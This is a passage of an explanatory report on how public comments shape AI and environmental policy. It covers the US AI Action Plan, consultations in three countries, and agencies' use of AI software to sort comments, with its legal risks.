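Dated drafts and meeting records can help separate these explanations. If an exemption first appears in a draft written after the comment period and uses an unusual definition found in only one comment, that comment is a plausible source. If the exemption appears in a memo from before the period opened, the comment cannot have introduced it. Such records would also help with the South Coast vote on gas appliances, where the suspect emails were only one source of pressure on the board.

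### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is harder to study than an EPA rule because the White House published no draft for comment. Researchers can only compare the comments with the finished document, as Karakanta and colleagues did. IAPP made a similar comparison for the 755 responses from organisations and found three kinds of result.

Some common requests appeared in the plan, including AI education and training, more data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The comments may have encouraged these policies, but the administration already had reasons to pursue them. The plan's education section, for example, cites two earlier executive orders on education and workforce training.

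Only a few organisations made "woke AI" a priority in their comments, yet it became one of the plan's main concerns. The plan also put more emphasis on export controls and semiconductor manufacturing than the comments did. These differences suggest that the administration followed its own agenda on at least some subjects.

A shared topic can also hide a disagreement. Many organisations wanted the government to keep or build on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan kept the framework but called for revising it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A program that matched topics would count their requests as granted, although an organisation that wanted the framework left alone might disagree.

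Three common concerns were missing from the plan: copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The privacy law may have been left out because, as IAPP notes, the plan did not cover legislative priorities. Copyright is a more striking omission, since nearly all the individuals and numerous organisations raised it and that many comments were still not enough to get it into the plan.

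But the comments may have had an effect even though the plan does not mention copyright. Officials were aware of the issue, because President Trump discussed it in the speech announcing the plan and warned against letting copyright enforcement hold back innovation. The Copyright Alliance wanted the government to leave the question to the courts, while AI Progress wanted it to endorse fair use. Omitting copyright gave the Alliance part of what it wanted and denied AI Progress its main request. Rights holders' comments might have kept a fair use statement out of the plan, or the White House might never have considered including one. Readers cannot tell which happened from the published texts, but internal drafts could settle the question.

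### Consultations in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked for published evidence that governments had used comments on AI. They compared a 2023 Australian discussion paper (510 submissions), a 2024 Colombian roadmap (73) and the US NTIA's 2024 request for comment on openly released AI models (326). They rated each government on a scale that runs from informing the public to giving it the final decision. All three informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none qualified as "responsive".

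Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final document did not list any resulting changes. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders before it opened the draft to the public, so their ideas could have reached the roadmap without any public comments.

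The rating seems harsh on Australia. Its government held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, then published a report connecting people's concerns to planned measures. These included a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards, which submissions had called for. Aaronson and Moreno describe how feedback influenced the group's creation, but still conclude that none of the governments really changed policy in response to comments.

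In the American case, NTIA's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. One can fairly criticize the agency's transparency for this, but it is weaker evidence about whether the comments had influence, because officials can use an idea without saying where they got it. The Action Plan request expressly allowed officials to do so.

### Software that sorts comments

Officials may see a comment only after other people or programs have processed it. *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper by the contractor Cadmus, describes this processing for an EPA docket with about 120,500 mass mailings. A contractor downloads the comments, converts them to Word files and adds identifying details. Trained reviewers code the contents, and an outside contractor sorts them by topic before the EPA's final review.

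Spangher and colleagues found that at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reports that the EPA has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments in "certain rulemakings".

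Sorting saves time, but it can hide a point that only one person makes. A nurse might sign a union's 300-word letter about AI in hospitals and add 25 words at the end, reporting that her hospital's system gives the wrong priority to patients transferred from other clinics. With three-word shingles, her letter and the template have a Jaccard similarity of 298/323, or 0.92. Software with a threshold of 0.90 would group her letter with the others, and an official who read only the sample letter would miss the fault she reported.

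Fixing this takes little effort. The software can remove the template from each letter and show officials what remains. If 200 people out of 10,000 each add 25 words, someone has to read only 5,000 words. Labels such as "support" and "oppose" create a similar problem, since the nurse may support the proposed rule while pointing out a danger it fails to address.

US law gives agencies some freedom in how they read duplicate comments. Texifter, which sells comment-analysis software, quotes an ACUS recommendation that agencies must consider all comments, but that a person need not read every identical or nearly identical one. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) also notes that agencies must consider all relevant submissions. The word "nearly" creates a difficulty, because the nurse's letter is nearly identical to thousands of others, but her 25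 words may be the most relevant in the group.

Courts could object if software gives officials a distorted view of the comments. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. They think this warning could also apply to summaries written by a language model. Agencies already have to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules, so Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model should explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model.

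They call their analysis provisional and direct it mainly at agencies that would accept AI output with little review. A proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment. The EPA, by contrast, says its comment processing still requires human supervision. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI, partly because it is hard to explain how the systems reach their conclusions. That is a greater concern when AI writes the agency's reasons than when it groups letters, because staff can check a group by reading the letters in it.

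If the nurse had answered an RFI instead, she would probably have no legal remedy for a lost comment.

A detailed reply doesn't prove that officials considered a comment either. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida warns that AI could produce thorough answers to comments that nobody at the agency had read in full. An agency could also instruct a model to reject all criticism. Officials can ignore comments without AI, but Aida argues that a staff member who has to write a rebuttal may start to doubt it. If AI writes more of the replies, researchers will have even less reason to treat a reply as evidence that the agency relied on the comment.

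Environmental groups have asked the EPA for a "detailed disclosure" of any AI it used in repealing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). Congress already requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and a post on Notice & Comment argues that the public may be entitled to more detail about individual rulemakings. Aida suggests disclosing the models and perhaps the prompts.

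Researchers studying influence would also need the program's output, including the group it assigned to each comment and the summaries that officials read. If those records showed that officials saw only the union's sample letter, the nurse's comment could not have influenced the rule, even if the final text fixed the problem she described.
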